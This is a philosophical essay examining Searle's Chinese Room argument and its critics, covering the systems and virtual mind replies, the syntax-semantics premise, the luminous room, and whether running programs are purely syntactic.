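The conclusion follows from the premises, and most critics agree that the man would learn no Chinese. The difficulty is what counts as the system that runs the program. A computer has a processor, which carries out the steps, and a memory, which holds the program and the data. The man corresponds to the processor, and the rules and papers correspond to the memory. If strong AI attributes understanding to the whole computer, its counterpart in the story is the man together with his rules and papers, but the second premise concerns only the man. AI researchers were themselves imprecise about this. Schank attributed understanding to a computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in its text.

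According to the systems reply, the man is only a part of a system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle found it hard to see how anyone could believe that a person who knows no Chinese, plus some bits of paper, might understand it. His main answer was to suppose that the man memorises the rules and all the symbols, does every step in his head, and works outdoors. The system then contains nothing that isn't in him. He still doesn't know that the story is about hamburgers, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't know it either.

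In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), the philosopher Jack Copeland objected to the form of the reasoning in both versions of the story. In the original version, Searle infers that the whole system does not understand Chinese because the man, who is one part of it, does not. That kind of inference is invalid, since a company may sell pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. In the memorised version, the system is part of the man, so the inference needs a different principle, that if a person cannot do something, no part of him can.

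Copeland thinks this principle is false, and gives a counterexample. AI researchers install a program in a small area of a man's brain, without impairing his other abilities, and the program proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the formulae appear on a screen and doesn't understand them, yet a part of him is proving them. Searle could answer that the man can prove the theorems, although he denies it. But then the man who has memorised the Chinese rules might also understand Chinese although he denies it, and Searle would lose his evidence that he doesn't.

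Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, calls Copeland's kidnapping example wildly imaginative and totally implausible. He also rejects a later example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but the organisation that employs him might. Damper points out that companies can have assets because the law created them to stand in for individuals, and that rooms are not like that. This is true, but Copeland needs only one case in which the premise is true and the conclusion false to show that the form of inference is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a less fanciful example from his later work, in which parts of our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball could not solve such an equation.

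Copeland claims only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system in the room understands it. He does not claim that the system does, and he thinks Schank's program understood nothing.

Searle also argues that the systems reply would make understanding far too common. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, so it would understand too. A defender can answer that stomachs don't reply to questions in Chinese. Searle anticipates this and says that the Chinese is information only to the programmers and interpreters, who could treat food as information as well if they wanted to. Whether that is enough to make a stomach run a program depends on what running a program involves, which bears on his first premise, that programs are purely syntactic.

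The philosophers David Cole and Tim Maudlin gave a different response, now known as the virtual mind reply. They suggest that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is a further mind, distinct from both the man and the man with his papers, that exists because the program is running, as a character in a video game does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole's argument starts from how little Searle tells us about the conversation. To pass for a native speaker, the room has to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers will express beliefs, memories and preferences that come from the program and its data, and will not be about Searle's height or breakfast. So if somebody understands the questions, it is not Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that nobody does.

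Cole adds a case in which one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of beliefs and memories, and the Korean answers express another. Each speaker denies knowing the other's language. No single mind could have both sets of traits, so neither speaker can be identical to whoever or whatever runs the program. Maudlin makes the same point about the man who has memorised everything. Nothing Searle says rules out what Maudlin calls "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" in one body.

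Cole's argument is conditional, and it is easy to read too much into it. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have nothing in common, and we don't conclude that there are two extra minds. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose goes further and finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could create a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the person's own consciousness. This does sound implausible, but Searle must rule it out to refute strong AI, and its implausibility is not enough to do that.

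Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand. That is a fair criticism of anyone who makes this claim, but Copeland, Cole and Maudlin say only that the system might understand. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) repeated the story about memorising everything, but he also argued more generally that shuffling symbols gives neither the person nor the whole room access to their meanings. This principle about syntax and semantics does not depend on what the man in the room would notice, so it needs its own defence.

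### The argument without the room

The principle is a premise of a wider argument, which Searle set out in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science* and restated in 1990. It has three premises, which the 1990 article calls axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

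Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. This argument does not mention a room, and it covers every program and every mental state that has content, whereas the narrow argument was about understanding Chinese.

To test its validity, suppose the conclusion is false, so that some program is sufficient for a mind. By the second premise, whatever has a mind has semantic contents, so the program is sufficient for semantics. By the first premise the program is syntax. Some syntax is therefore sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third premise. (The words "constitutive of" add little here. If understanding consisted in running a certain program, anything that ran it would understand, so a program that is not sufficient is not constitutive either.)

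The argument is therefore valid, but only on strong readings of two premises. The first has to mean that programs are purely syntactic. If running a program necessarily involved something more, that might supply the semantics, which is why several critics attack this premise. The third has to mean that no syntax is sufficient for semantics. The weaker claim that syntax is not always sufficient is obviously true, since the pq-system has plenty of syntax and nobody thinks it understands addition. But that claim is consistent with strong AI, whose defenders said only that the right program would understand.

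### What "by itself" excludes

The phrase "by itself" in the third premise is also ambiguous. Searle might mean that syntax does not logically guarantee semantics, or that syntax never produces it. The first claim does not imply the second. Striking a match does not logically guarantee a flame, since the idea of a match failing to light is not contradictory, but striking matches often produces flames.

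If the premise is only about logical guarantees, the conclusion is that a system could, without contradiction, run any program and have no mind. That seems to be enough against strong AI as Searle defines it in 1990, the view that computers with the right programs "must be thinking" because there is nothing more to thinking than running those programs. His reply to early critics also fits this reading, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as arguing that it "would be possible" for someone to run the program without the right kind of intentionality. But the conclusion still allows that every computer running a good enough program understands Chinese. Searle partly accepts this, saying that he has not tried to prove that computers cannot think, and that we might come to create thinking systems artificially.

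Elsewhere Searle makes claims that require the stronger reading. In 1980 he claimed that a programmed computer understands "exactly nothing", like a car or an adding machine. His two main propositions were that brains cause intentionality and that running a program is never sufficient for it. He claimed that, as a strict logical consequence, brains cannot produce intentionality by running a program. If "sufficient" means logically sufficient, this does not follow. Given the laws of nature, brains might produce intentionality by running a program, just as we produce flames by striking matches.

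The same standard has to apply to neurons. Searle holds that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and he regards this as an empirical fact about causes. There seems to be no contradiction in the idea of neurons firing in a creature with no thoughts, so neurons do not logically guarantee a mind either. If they count as sufficient because they cause minds in the actual world, we should ask whether running the right program does too. Definitions cannot settle that question. The thought experiment could, if we knew that nothing in the room understood Chinese, because the program would then have run without producing understanding. Copeland, Cole and Maudlin dispute the claim that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

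Searle answers that programs are the wrong sort of thing to cause minds. The same program can run on silicon chips, on water pipes, or, in an example he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. On his view, a program's only causal power is to produce its next step. This is a serious point about programs in the abstract. But a running program is a physical process, and whether we can treat it as pure syntax is again a question about the first premise.

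Michael Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, illustrates the gap between the two readings with a possible world exactly like ours except for one extra law of nature, by which semantic properties emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world, a man could follow rules for Chinese symbols and understand nothing, as in Searle's story, if his rules were not rich enough, but rich enough rules would produce understanding. Shaffer points out that nothing in Searle's story shows that this world is impossible, and he adds that it may be the actual one. He concludes that Searle has not established that syntax is insufficient for semantics.

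A defender of Searle can reply that syntax in Shaffer's world depends on an extra law, so syntax alone still does not guarantee semantics. That is correct if Searle's premise is about logical guarantees. But the reply gives up the stronger claim that no machine could understand because of the program it runs, since machines in Shaffer's world do.

### A logical truth?

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a machine think?* (1990), they say that the third axiom already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. Assuming this axiom comes close to assuming that strong AI is false, and they take this to be why Searle needed a thought experiment.

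Searle describes the support for this premise in two ways within one article. He first presents it as the point the Chinese Room demonstrated. He then says that it is true by definition "at one level", and later, replying to the Churchlands, that he spent little time arguing for it because he takes it to be a logical truth. By 2002, in a passage Damper quotes, he said that the Chinese Room Argument itself rests on two "absolutely fundamental logical truths", that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. On this account, the thought experiment illustrates the premise, and the man's ignorance of Chinese is no longer evidence for it.

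The definitions show that syntax and semantics are different, but it does not follow that one is never sufficient for the other. Being scarlet, for example, is a different property from being red, since many red things are not scarlet, but anything scarlet is red. Someone who accepts all the definitions can still ask whether systems with the right syntactic organisation always have semantic contents. Shaffer similarly objects that Searle cannot simply assert as a logical truth that syntax is insufficient for semantics, because that is the question at issue.

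Searle does offer an argument for the logical claim. Suppose that Chinese thinking is somehow going on in the room, undetected. The bored man decides to interpret the symbols as moves in a chess game, and someone looking through the window decides that they are stock market predictions. Searle asks whether the system is then giving off a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics, or both. He answers that the symbols can be interpreted in unlimited ways, because they are purely formal and have no meaning of their own.

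This resembles Putnam's permutation argument, and it is convincing about symbols considered only as shapes but less so about systems that run programs. An onlooker could also interpret the firing of someone's neurons as chess moves, and Searle would rightly say that this does not change what the person is thinking. So being able to reinterpret a system's states does not show that they have no content of their own. To conclude that about the room, we would already need to know that its states have no content that onlookers could misinterpret.

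### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland do not claim to know that the third axiom is false. They argue that the Chinese Room fails to support it, by giving an argument of the same form whose conclusion is known to be wrong:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.

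Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, shortly after he suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. To support the argument's third premise, that forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to be full of light, but anyone can see that it is pitch-black.

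Maxwell could correctly reply that the room does contain luminance, but of a kind too feeble for us to see, because the man is moving the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. At one oscillation a second, the waves would be about 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The room's dark appearance is therefore no evidence against his theory. The Churchlands argue that the Chinese Room may likewise look "semantically dark" to people who have no theory of what understanding is, and that this is little evidence about whether rule-governed symbol manipulation could amount to understanding.

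The example also threatens the weaker reading of Searle's premise. Ordinary light is electromagnetic radiation, but in 1864 one could have said that "electromagnetic wave" and "light" have different meanings, and that there is no contradiction in supposing that the waves exist without the light. If understanding were running a certain kind of program in the way that light is radiation, we might find it just as easy to imagine the program without the understanding, even though that would be impossible.

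Searle replies that the two cases differ because the account of light is a causal story about physical waves, while 0s and 1s have no physical properties for research to discover. If we take syntax as purely formal, it has no causal powers and the analogy fails. If we mean the physics of the machine running the program, the analogy holds but does not help strong AI, which treats the physics as irrelevant. This dilemma would be decisive if it covered every option. A third option is that what matters is the pattern of causes that different physical machines can share when they run the same program, and whether this works also depends on the first premise.

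The analogy has a weakness that favours Searle. Maxwell's equations predicted that his waves would travel at the speed of light, but nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol manipulation could amount to meaning. The luminous room therefore gives us a reason to doubt the intuition that the Chinese Room lacks understanding, but no reason to think that it understands. The Churchlands themselves considered a machine that follows rules for symbols unlikely to think, because such machines had done badly at tasks that brains do quickly and well. They had more hope for networks that resemble the brain.

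### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Searle answered that hope with another thought experiment, the Chinese gym. A hall full of English speakers do the work of the units and connections of a neural network. None of them knows any Chinese, but together they produce correct answers to Chinese questions. (The idea had appeared in fiction. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.)

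Searle's Chinese gym is weaker than his Chinese Room as an argument that the whole system doesn't understand. Churchland and Churchland point out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They calculate that a gym with one person per neuron and one child per connection would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths, and they believe that a properly organised system of that size probably would think.

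Copeland finds a second gap. Even if the crowd in the gym understands nothing, it is only simulating a network, and Searle has always insisted that simulations lack the properties of what they simulate. We can't infer from the crowd that a real network understands nothing, just as we can't infer from a simulated storm that real storms leave people dry. This objection is a good one for networks built as physical devices, but it does not help the case for present-day language models. They normally exist only as programs running on digital computers, so a person who worked through the arithmetic would be running the same program, as in the original room.

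Chang-Eop Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a paper of 2026, argues that the Chinese Room persuades people because of an outdated picture of how computers work. Kim calls it an "implementation-dependent" thought experiment, and contrasts it with the trolley problem, in which the choice between five lives and one is just as hard whatever the vehicle is. Two assumptions lie behind the picture:

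- Programmers write the rules in advance and the rules never change. The symbols have no relations to one another beyond those the rules state, so that the symbols for "mountain" and "river" are no more alike than any other two.
- Nothing in the room has any access to what kind of work is going on. It makes no difference to the man whether a question is about emotions or geography.

Kim thinks this describes AI in 1980 fairly but is a poor description of systems that learn. Training sets a network's weights, and words with related meanings acquire related internal states. In some experiments, language models have reported, though unreliably, on changes that researchers made to those states. Kim says the intuition behind Searle's conclusion needs re-examining, but does not claim that this refutes the conclusion.

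Searle tried to rule out this kind of objection from the start. He wrote that nothing in his argument "depends upon the details of Schank's programs", and that it applied equally to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. He is right about the man in the room. We can give him the weights of a language model and rules for multiplying and adding them. With a hundred billion weights, each new token takes roughly that many multiplications, so at one a second he would need more than three thousand years per token. He would learn no Chinese in that time, and he could not tell whether a programmer had written the numbers or training had produced them. The numbers would not normally change while he worked, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers questions. If learning were required, he could also carry out the training by hand, since training is a program too.

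So Kim's objection does not affect the claim that the man understands nothing. It does not affect the third premise either, if that premise is a logical truth, because syntax that a machine has learned is still syntax. It matters for the step from the man's ignorance to the conclusion that nothing else in the room understands, because that step depends on intuition and the details influence what people find plausible. It is easier to be confident that a script about restaurants and a page of matching rules understand nothing than to be confident of the same about a hundred billion numbers whose organisation nobody has fully worked out. Damper had already argued that the thought experiment leaves too many details for its audience to fill in, and that nobody knows what it would be like to carry out such a program in one's head.

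But Kim is probably wrong to attribute the simple picture to Searle's room. Kim gives the room a score of nearly zero for capturing the structure of the world, arguing that its rulebook relates symbols only arbitrarily. Yet the man in the room gives answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. For him to do that with new stories, the rules must somehow reflect, as even Schank's script did, that people who storm out over a burned hamburger have usually not eaten it.

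## Whether a running program is only syntax

Searle's first premise is that programs are purely syntactic. This is plausible if a program is a text, since a text does nothing by itself. But strong AI was a claim about computers that run programs, and a running computer is a physical object in which voltages open and close switches. The premise therefore counts against strong AI only if it is also true of running computers.

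### Recipes and cakes

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) observes that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. He suspects that some of Searle's support comes from people who confuse this obvious fact with the much bolder claim that no running program could produce a mind.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, makes a similar point with a parody of Searle's argument, which goes roughly like this:

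1. A recipe is syntactic, since it is a string of words.
2. Syntax is not enough to make anything crumbly.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The premises are true but the conclusion is false. The argument moves from the words of the recipe, in its second line, to what happens when a cook follows them, in its last. Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same mistake when he moves from programs to their implementation, the relation between an abstract program and a physical system that runs it. In an earlier version, posted to an internet discussion group, Chalmers (1990) compared the cook to a compiler, the software that translates a program into steps a particular machine can carry out.

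The parody works against the argument as Searle worded it, but he can repair the wording. A recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, which are part of why the cake is crumbly, so someone who goes through the steps with sand has not followed the recipe. A program specifies no particular material, so Searle can argue that all the machines running it share only a formal pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2010 passage in which he makes nearly the same point. He writes that the notion of the "same implemented program" picks out a class of systems regardless of what they are made of, and so leaves out the powers by which brains cause thought.

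Andrew Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, works out a version of this kind. On the account of programs he attributes to Searle, a program is a set of rules such as "if in state S1 with input I1, go to state S2 and give output O1". A machine runs the program if the states in the rules can be paired with physical states of the machine that follow one another as the rules require, and would do so in other circumstances. Programming a machine is then only arranging how its internal states lead to one another. If no way of relating symbols to one another is enough to make any of them about Vienna, no program is enough to make a machine think about Vienna. The parody does not apply to this argument, which is about running machines.

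Chalmers would still object to the word "syntactic". Each state of a running machine causes the next, whereas the lines of a derivation merely stand in an order. He holds that calling such a process syntactic stretches the word beyond the sense in which it is plausible that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Melnyk's support for that premise illustrates Chalmers's point. Someone could learn every grammatical rule of Russian without knowing what a single Russian word means, but this is a fact about knowing rules, and it is a further step to say that no process governed by rules could have content. However, Chalmers has not shown that any such process has content. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) grants that how a running program comes to mean anything is a substantial question, and adds that the same question arises for brains.

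Melnyk proposes a different account of running a program, in which some of the machine's states must also have causal links to the outside world. As a crude illustration, the state for input I1 might have to depend by natural law on red objects, and the state for I2 on round ones. Running a program would then involve relations between symbols and other things, and Searle's premise about syntax does not apply to such relations. Melnyk claims only that Searle has given no reason to prefer his own account to this one.

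There is some reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer Searle's description to Melnyk's. Programmers would normally say that a computer is still running the same program after someone unplugs its camera, but on Melnyk's account it may not be. It seems simpler to say, as Searle would, that the program is the same and its states have lost their connection with the world. The causal links matter on either description, and whether they can give symbols meaning is a question about theories of reference.

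### Instructions that make things happen

The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected to the claim that programs are purely syntactic. She argued in 1988 that a program's instructions differ from the sentences of an uninterpreted calculus because they make a machine do things. When a processor reaches an instruction to copy a number from one place in memory to another, it copies the number. Boden took this causal link between an instruction and its effect to be a minimal kind of meaning.

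Dennett makes the related complaint that a program is just a pattern of marks, "as inert as wallpaper", without the machine language that fixes what each instruction does. He also mentions lawsuits over whether two programs that do the same things in the world but differ in form count as the same program. A program is not a purely formal object if the details of how it works in a machine are essential to it.

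These points may show that programs are not pure syntax, but they don't help strong AI much. An instruction to copy what is in memory location 7 is at most about location 7, and it would be the same instruction whether the location held part of a Chinese story about hamburgers or part of a payroll. It is also doubtful that reliably causing an effect amounts to meaning something, since a key reliably opens a lock but its shape doesn't mean "open".

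### The wall that runs WordStar

In his 1990 address, Searle said that the Chinese Room argument had been wrong to assume that describing a computer as manipulating symbols was unproblematic. A home computer contains no 0s and 1s, only physical states that people treat as 0s and 1s. Writers who favour the computational view have suggested that a computer could also be made from trained pigeons, or from an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. Nobody says this of a carburettor, because a carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, whereas a computer, on the standard definition, only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s.

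Searle concluded that everything is a computer. The wall behind him, he argued, contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He also concluded that syntax, unlike mass, is not something physics could discover, because physical states are symbols only relative to someone who treats them as symbols.

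He did not say how to find WordStar in the wall, but Putnam had given a recipe for simple machines in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how it works. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Let s1 be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the second minute, and so on up to s7. Now define:

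- state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7;
- state b as being in s2, s4 or s6.

The rock goes through the sequence abababa, just as the machine goes through ABABABA. The same argument applies to any other machine of this kind that takes no input.

Chalmers replies that this describes only what the rock happened to do. A system runs a program only if it would go into state b whenever it was in state a, however it had reached a. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither a nor b. The system must also be able to carry out steps of the program that never come up. WordStar would have done something different if the user had pressed another key, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that. Copeland, Block and Haugeland have made similar objections.

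Chalmers found, however, that this requirement alone excludes little. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably runs through a fixed series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is in. A mark on the surface could serve as a dial. We can pair each combination of clock state and dial position with a state of the machine. One dial position covers the actual run, and the others cover the runs that would have started from other states. The rock then satisfies every requirement about what would have happened, so by this standard it runs any program that takes no input.

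Programs that take input are harder to run, because the system must at least respond to the inputs in the right way. Yet Chalmers found an odd result even for these programs. One such program works out whether a number is prime and then prints zero in either case. A device that prints zero without testing the number also counts as running this program, if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

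Chalmers's remedy is to consider the parts of each state. A word processor's state consists of the contents of many memory cells, and the program determines how each cell's next contents depend on the others. He requires each cell to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies. With 1,000 cells and ten possible values for each, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> overall states, and each must lead to the correct next state. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>) raised to the power 10<sup>1000</sup>. He grants that nobody can prove that a wall fails the test while the fundamental constituents of matter remain unknown, but it would take a remarkable argument to show that one passes.

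Haugeland argues, without relying on probabilities, that a system contains symbols only if there are reliable ways of writing them and reading them back. When a computer stores a 1, one circuit puts a memory cell into a certain state, and other circuits later respond to it as they would to any other stored 1. Nothing in the wall writes the pattern of molecules that supposedly matches WordStar, or responds to it as the same pattern when it occurs again. The person who finds the match has to do all the reading, and must already know the program to do so.

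Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the weaker claim that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same steps as a given machine on a given run. This matters if the steps a system actually takes are enough for a mind. Maudlin had raised the related question of how cutting a connection that a system isn't using could change what it is experiencing. That question is hard to answer for experience but easier for meaning, because whether a woman means cats by "cat" plausibly depends on what she would say about dogs and toy cats, even if nobody asks her about them today.

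Searle anticipated this reply. He thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations among program states, would probably stop every wall from counting as a computer. But he thought the wall problem resulted from a deeper one, which is that someone still has to assign a computational role to the physical states. In the same way, we might discover objects in nature shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair unless someone uses it or regards it as one.

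### Which computation is it?

A simple electrical component shows that Searle was right on one point. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a component with two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts. The output is 4 volts if both inputs are, and 7 volts otherwise. We can let 4 volts stand for 1 and 7 volts for 0, or the other way round.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 4 volts is 1 | If 4 volts is 0 |
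|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

If 4 volts counts as 1, the component computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 4 volts counts as 0, it computes "or", because the output is 1 when at least one input is. The voltages are the same in both cases, and so are the voltages that other inputs would have produced.

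Chalmers can answer that these descriptions differ only in their labels, and that the pattern of causes he cares about is the same under both. He also accepts that a machine can run several programs at once, and that an observer's interests determine which one she attends to. But he maintains that whether the machine runs any particular program is an objective question.

A component with three levels is a harder case for him. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count high as 1 and everything else as 0, it computes "and". If we count low as 0 and everything else as 1, it computes "or". Both ways of grouping the physical states satisfy every causal requirement. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that the available theories of implementation allow one system to run different complex programs at the same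 time. If running the right program were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, settles which computation a device performs. Christopher Peacocke and Oron Shagrir have defended semantic accounts, on which the computation depends partly on what the device's states represent. If the three-level component is part of an alarm, and high represents an open door, the component computes whether both doors are open. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account does not appeal to representation. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences between them. If the alarm bell responds to high but not to middle or low, the component computes "and", whatever the voltages represent.

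On a semantic account of computation, Searle's premise that programs are only syntax is false of running programs, because we can't fully say which computation a machine performs without mentioning what some of its states represent. But this does little to help strong AI. If a computation's content partly determines which computation it is, then performing it can't be what gave the machine that content. Chalmers similarly worries that if we build meaning into the definition of computation, we can hardly use computation to explain it, because meaning is so poorly understood. He also points out that a machine with randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation and still compute.

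On Piccinini's account the premise is true, at least in the sense that running a program does not by definition involve meaning. Whether a machine is running a program is also a fact about the machine, provided that mechanisms have functions independently of observers. Searle would deny that computers have such functions, and a chip's function does seem to depend on the people who designed it. But that doesn't make it depend on whoever is observing the chip. Once the component is wired to the bell, an observer can't make the alarm go off with one door open by deciding to read the voltages differently.

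### Searle's two arguments together

Searle summed up the relation between his arguments by saying that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax and syntax is not intrinsic to physics. The second claim limits what the first can show about machines. If syntax exists only relative to an observer, then "programs are syntactic" describes how people regard a machine, and the machine itself has only voltages and causes. The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics would then imply only that regarding a machine as manipulating symbols doesn't make it understand anything, and nobody thought it did. Whether the voltages and causes could produce understanding would remain an open question.

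This doesn't trouble Searle, who allows that a machine might think because of its physical causal powers and denies only that it could think because of its program. On his later view, a program doesn't exist apart from the hardware and so has no causal powers of its own. If he is right, this is a more direct objection to strong AI than the Chinese Room, and it doesn't need the premise about syntax and semantics. But it gives no reason to think any particular computer lacks understanding.

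Searle saw a difficulty for this view. We often explain what a computer does by citing its program, for example when we say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. He answers that such explanations rely on the programmer's intentions, just as we might explain why a book begins with happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. Those intentions explain how vi got into the machine. But the machine would respond to the key in the same way if everyone forgot about it, and running vi differs physically from running emacs because what is stored in memory is different.

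The later view also affects the Chinese Room. The thought experiment relies on the claim that a computer, as such, has nothing that the man in the room lacks. But Searle says that a person who consciously follows rules is really carrying out a program, whether or not anyone else thinks so, while an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. On this account, each step in the room happens because the man understands an English instruction, whereas each step in the computer happens because one voltage changes another. The man's ignorance of Chinese shows what someone can fail to learn by following instructions, but it is less clear what it shows about a process in which nobody follows instructions.

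### Whether the right causes could be enough

Chalmers goes further and argues that some running programs would have minds. He imagines a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker neuron by neuron. Tiny demons then replace her neurons one at a time, each taking in and sending out the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Next, one demon takes over the work of two neighbours, keeping track of each neuron on a slip of paper, and the merging continues until a single demon runs around the skull updating billions of slips. The result is the Chinese Room, with the demon as the man. At every stage the parts affect one another in the same pattern. If her conscious experience had disappeared along the way, it would have faded or changed without her being able to report any difference, because everything she said would have stayed the same. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that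 the final system has her experiences, though the demon does not.

Chalmers gives a similar answer to the objection that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. Being a hurricane depends on wind and water as well as organisation, so a simulation of a hurricane isn't one. But a simulation of a system with a causal loop does contain a causal loop. He thinks conscious experience, like the loop, depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. Meaning is not quite the same, since he accepts that what a belief is about can also depend on the believer's environment.

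Searle could accept every stage of the story and still reject the conclusion. According to Dennett, Searle holds that a robot might get about in the world successfully and be a "total zombie". Searle would then have to explain why replacing one neuron, or merging two demons, should matter when the woman's behaviour shows no difference. Dennett himself thinks that running the right program is enough for meaning, but only if the machine is fast enough. He imagines a machine made of beer cans and string that runs a program a million times more slowly than another machine. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world.

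At best, the demon thought experiment shows that a program has a mind if it reproduces the organisation of a brain in enough detail. That conclusion is too narrow to support strong AI for most programs. Schank's program did not reproduce a brain's organisation, and language models learn to predict text without copying anyone's neurons.

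## Why the two words are run together in AI debates

Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics can be read as several different claims, because people who argue about AI use both words in several senses. The senses vary partly because each word's meaning depends on what it is contrasted with. "Semantics" usually means whatever lies one step beyond the form that a field starts from. Linguists start from grammar, programmers from the text of a program, and search engine designers from spelling, so each can call something semantic that a philosopher would still count as form. Many writers also use "semantics" to mean understanding, and some philosophers hold that understanding requires consciousness. An argument can therefore start with one sense and end with another, and the change is hard to notice because the word stays the same.

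### The senses sorted

| Word | Sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Grammar | "Jerry loves Paul" is an English sentence and "loves Jerry Paul" is not. |
| Syntax | Rules on shapes | Anyone who has `if P then Q` and `P` may write `Q`. |
| Syntax | Any relation among symbols | A dictionary connects "dog" with "animal". |
| Syntax | The statistics of text | "Be" usually comes after "To be or not to". |
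| Semantics | Reference and truth | "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. |
| Semantics | Conceptual role | Anyone who accepts that Rex is a dog should accept that Rex is an animal. |
| Semantics | What a program does | An instruction makes a machine add 1 to a number in its memory. |
| Semantics | Understanding | A reader can answer new questions about a story. |
| Semantics | Conscious grasp of meaning | An English speaker hears "hamburger" and is aware of what it means. |

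Some of these senses overlap. The connection between "dog" and "animal" is both a relation among symbols and part of the conceptual role of "dog", so two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether to call it syntax or semantics. Soundness and completeness theorems in logic also encourage people to use the two words interchangeably, because they show that a relation defined by derivations coincides with one defined by interpretations.

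### Labels that look like meanings

In the 1960s some linguists, including Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal, described what words mean by attaching "semantic markers" to them. "Bachelor", for example, might get the markers (Human), (Male), (Adult) and (Unmarried). Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, objected that markers are only more symbols, in an artificial language he nicknamed Markerese. Someone could learn to translate English sentences into Markerese without knowing the conditions under which any of them is true. Lewis wrote that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", and thought that translating the sentences into Latin might serve as well.

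The markers are tempting because they are spelled like English words, such as "male", that readers already understand. If we replace them with M1, M2, M3 and M4, the rules for attaching markers work as before, but a reader learns only that "bachelor" goes with M1 to M4, and that "spinster" shares three of these and has M5 in place of M2. Lewis thought the method was also attractive because it needs only finitely many symbols and rules, but that this kept it from dealing with the relations between symbols and everything else.

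Lewis's alternative was to ask what a meaning does, and then look for something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true in various states of affairs, at various times and places, and for various speakers. Lewis therefore proposed a function that takes a combination of these factors and returns true or false. For "Here there are tigers", it returns true if the place has tigers and false if it doesn't. He granted that this is only part of a meaning, since every tautology has a function that always returns true, but tautologies do not all mean the same thing.

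Lewis gives us more than symbols, even though he has to describe his functions in words, because a description of a function is different from the function. He later answered Putnam with a similar distinction, between a sentence about causes and a cause. Anyone who understands Lewis's description knows something about tigers and places, unlike someone who has learned only Markerese.

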